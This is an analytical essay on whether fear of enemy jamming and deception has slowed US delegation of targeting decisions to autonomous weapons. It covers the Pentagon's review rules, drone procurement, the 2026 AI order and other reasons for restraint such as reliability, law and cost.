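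Congress should get better information from the annual reports that a December 2024 law requires the Pentagon to send to the defence committees until 2029. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the first report was due on 31 December 2025, and each one must list the weapons that officials have approved, have exempted by waiver or are still reviewing. Each report must also list any weapons they did not approve, which is the nearest thing to an official record of delegation being slowed. But a list of names would not show whether officials refused a weapon because decoys fooled it or because it was inaccurate or illegal. The summary of U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* says the Pentagon may put material in a classified annex, so the public might not see the list at all.

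A later law, as reproduced by AGORA, also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving a review, with a description of the weapon and the reasons for the waiver. If the Pentagon cited enemy jamming of the remotely controlled alternatives as a reason, the notice would be evidence that fear of interference had sped up delegation.

People who know the review disagree about how much of an obstacle it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, calls it "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz, whose office carried out that revision, describes the review as a simple checklist of rules, most of which already existed. Experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revision had turned a vague process into one that officers could complete. Horowitz also thinks a completed review could make hesitant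 troops more willing to use a weapon. If so, the review, which exists partly to guard against enemy interference, could increase the use of autonomy.

### The push to field more drones

The Pentagon kept quiet about reviews but announced several programmes to buy uncrewed machines. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, which aimed to field several thousand cheap drones within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak reported that the programme would probably force early decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. However, a military can buy thousands of drones and still have a person choose every target, and Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

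The White House's June 2026 order, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI. It also requires agencies to protect AI systems from interference and prepare for incidents including "adversarial attacks". It does not mention jamming or spoofing, but a classified annex due within 90 days may go further.

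The White House's remedies are contract clauses, security standards, joint exercises in which government and company teams attack AI systems, and an AI test range if Congress funds it. None of these requires weapons to be less autonomous.

The order also requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year, which CSIS says is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The White House's stated reason for the yearly review is that AI's capabilities are changing quickly, though officials could also use it to tighten the rules if deception became a serious problem in the field. A separate law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so Congress may know more than the public about the update that was due in September.

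Hegseth then began to bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes together. At the start of July 2026 he created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at a Marine Corps base in Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command under a four-star general in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

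*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the new command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable, obtained by Vincent, that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command needs a law, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass one.

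Their mission statement calls for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and for "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. It does not mention jamming, hacking or deception. Its reference to "adaptation" could include responding to enemy countermeasures, but Vincent quotes nothing more specific. Hegseth's argument was also about cost. He named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated French knights in armour.

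These decisions concern how many drones the United States buys and who manages them. They show that fear of interference has not stopped the Pentagon from investing in autonomy, but they don't show how much the drones will decide by themselves. Plans can also slip for lack of money, factories or working software, so a missed deadline would not be evidence that fear had slowed delegation.

The offices that might slow delegation have had less support. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The office in charge of the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told the auditors that weapons and other projects did not always follow the guidelines closely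 (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects in the survey included work on "counter-camouflage", presumably to find hidden targets, which would make enemy deception a reason to build more AI.

### Other reasons for restraint

The United States does still hold back in some areas, and most of that restraint has other plausible causes.

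Reliability is the strongest of the other reasons for delaying delegation. Bajak reports that developers must prove their AI is reliable and trustworthy before the military will field it, which would be true even if no enemy tried to fool it. In the early days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military site. The data was reportedly out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so the error can be explained without enemy tampering.

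Horowitz's view of which weapons are practical is also better explained by concern about reliability than by fear of deception. He finds it easier to imagine an autonomous weapon that attacks ships or aircraft than one that attacks individual people, and thinks an autonomous tank would need a lot of human oversight because it would meet so many situations. He also considers autonomous weapons increasingly critical for a war in the Pacific, where he expects communications to be unreliable. If deception were the main worry, the Pentagon should be most cautious against the opponents who are best at it. This is one former official's judgment, and the two concerns overlap, since camouflage is one reason land warfare is so difficult for a recognition model.

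The fear of deception overlaps just as much with legal concerns. Every American weapon must pass a legal review, and a drone that an enemy could easily trick into attacking buses might fail it. Officials would then record a legal objection, although the underlying problem was deception.

Ethical objections are easier to distinguish from fears of enemy interference. Senator Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm", an objection that would apply even if nobody could fool the algorithm. Gallego makes both kinds of argument. He warned in a letter to Hegseth that enemies might manipulate weapons the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry, but he told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and to go to war. He had received no reply about a week after sending the letter. His warning is an argument for slowing delegation,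 but the Pentagon has not publicly adopted it.

Cost explains some drone cancellations that might look like caution. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* reports that older drone programmes face cancellation because Pentagon leaders prefer cheap models they can field quickly. The replacements may well be more autonomous.

The most unusual explanation is a mistaken belief within the Pentagon that Directive 3000.09 prohibits autonomous weapons. Horowitz writes that many insiders believed this before the directive was revised in 2023, and that such myths still create real barriers because officers expect trouble from the bureaucracy. The misunderstanding persisted in June 2026, when a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz says those words do not appear in the directive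 and that his office left them out on purpose.

A mistaken belief that autonomous weapons are illegal can slow delegation as effectively as a real ban, because an officer who holds it won't propose such a weapon and senior officials never get to approve or refuse it. If fear of deception helped create that belief, it may have had an effect that no record of programme decisions would show. But Horowitz blames misunderstanding of the policy and doesn't mention deception as a cause.

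### What changes when the enemy is the reason

When governments do respond to enemy interference, the result is often something other than less autonomy:

| Decision | Interference that governments feared | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 | Spoofing, cyber attacks and adversarial attacks | More testing and security work |
| 2025 ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems | Tampering through the supply chain | A different supplier |
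| June 2026 order on military AI | Enemies or companies disabling AI systems | More security work and new contract terms |
| Ukraine's purchases of guidance software | Jamming | More autonomy near the target |
| American limits on AI in nuclear command | Compromise of strategic systems, among other dangers | A person stays in the decision |

Security work can still delay a weapon. If engineers spend an extra year making a drone's recognition model harder to fool, troops get the drone a year later. But the delay ends when the drone passes its tests, and a drone that has passed difficult tests is easier to trust with more decisions. A rule requiring a human in the loop limits the drone for as long as the rule is in force. In the senior review, officials can ask for more tests, which delays the weapon, or refuse it altogether.

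A change of supplier usually has even less effect on autonomy. In a recent dispute, for example, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic, which wanted to keep its model out of autonomous weapons.

Enemy action can push militaries towards autonomy even without jamming, as old defensive weapons show. Operators can switch the Phalanx gun to automatic when more missiles arrive than people can track, and the US Navy has recently used it to protect ships in the Red Sea from Houthi missiles, according to Horowitz.

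Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because fear of interference is one reason for keeping a person in the decision to use them. It is hard to say how much the fear contributes, since the moral and constitutional arguments would justify the same limit even if no enemy could interfere with the system.
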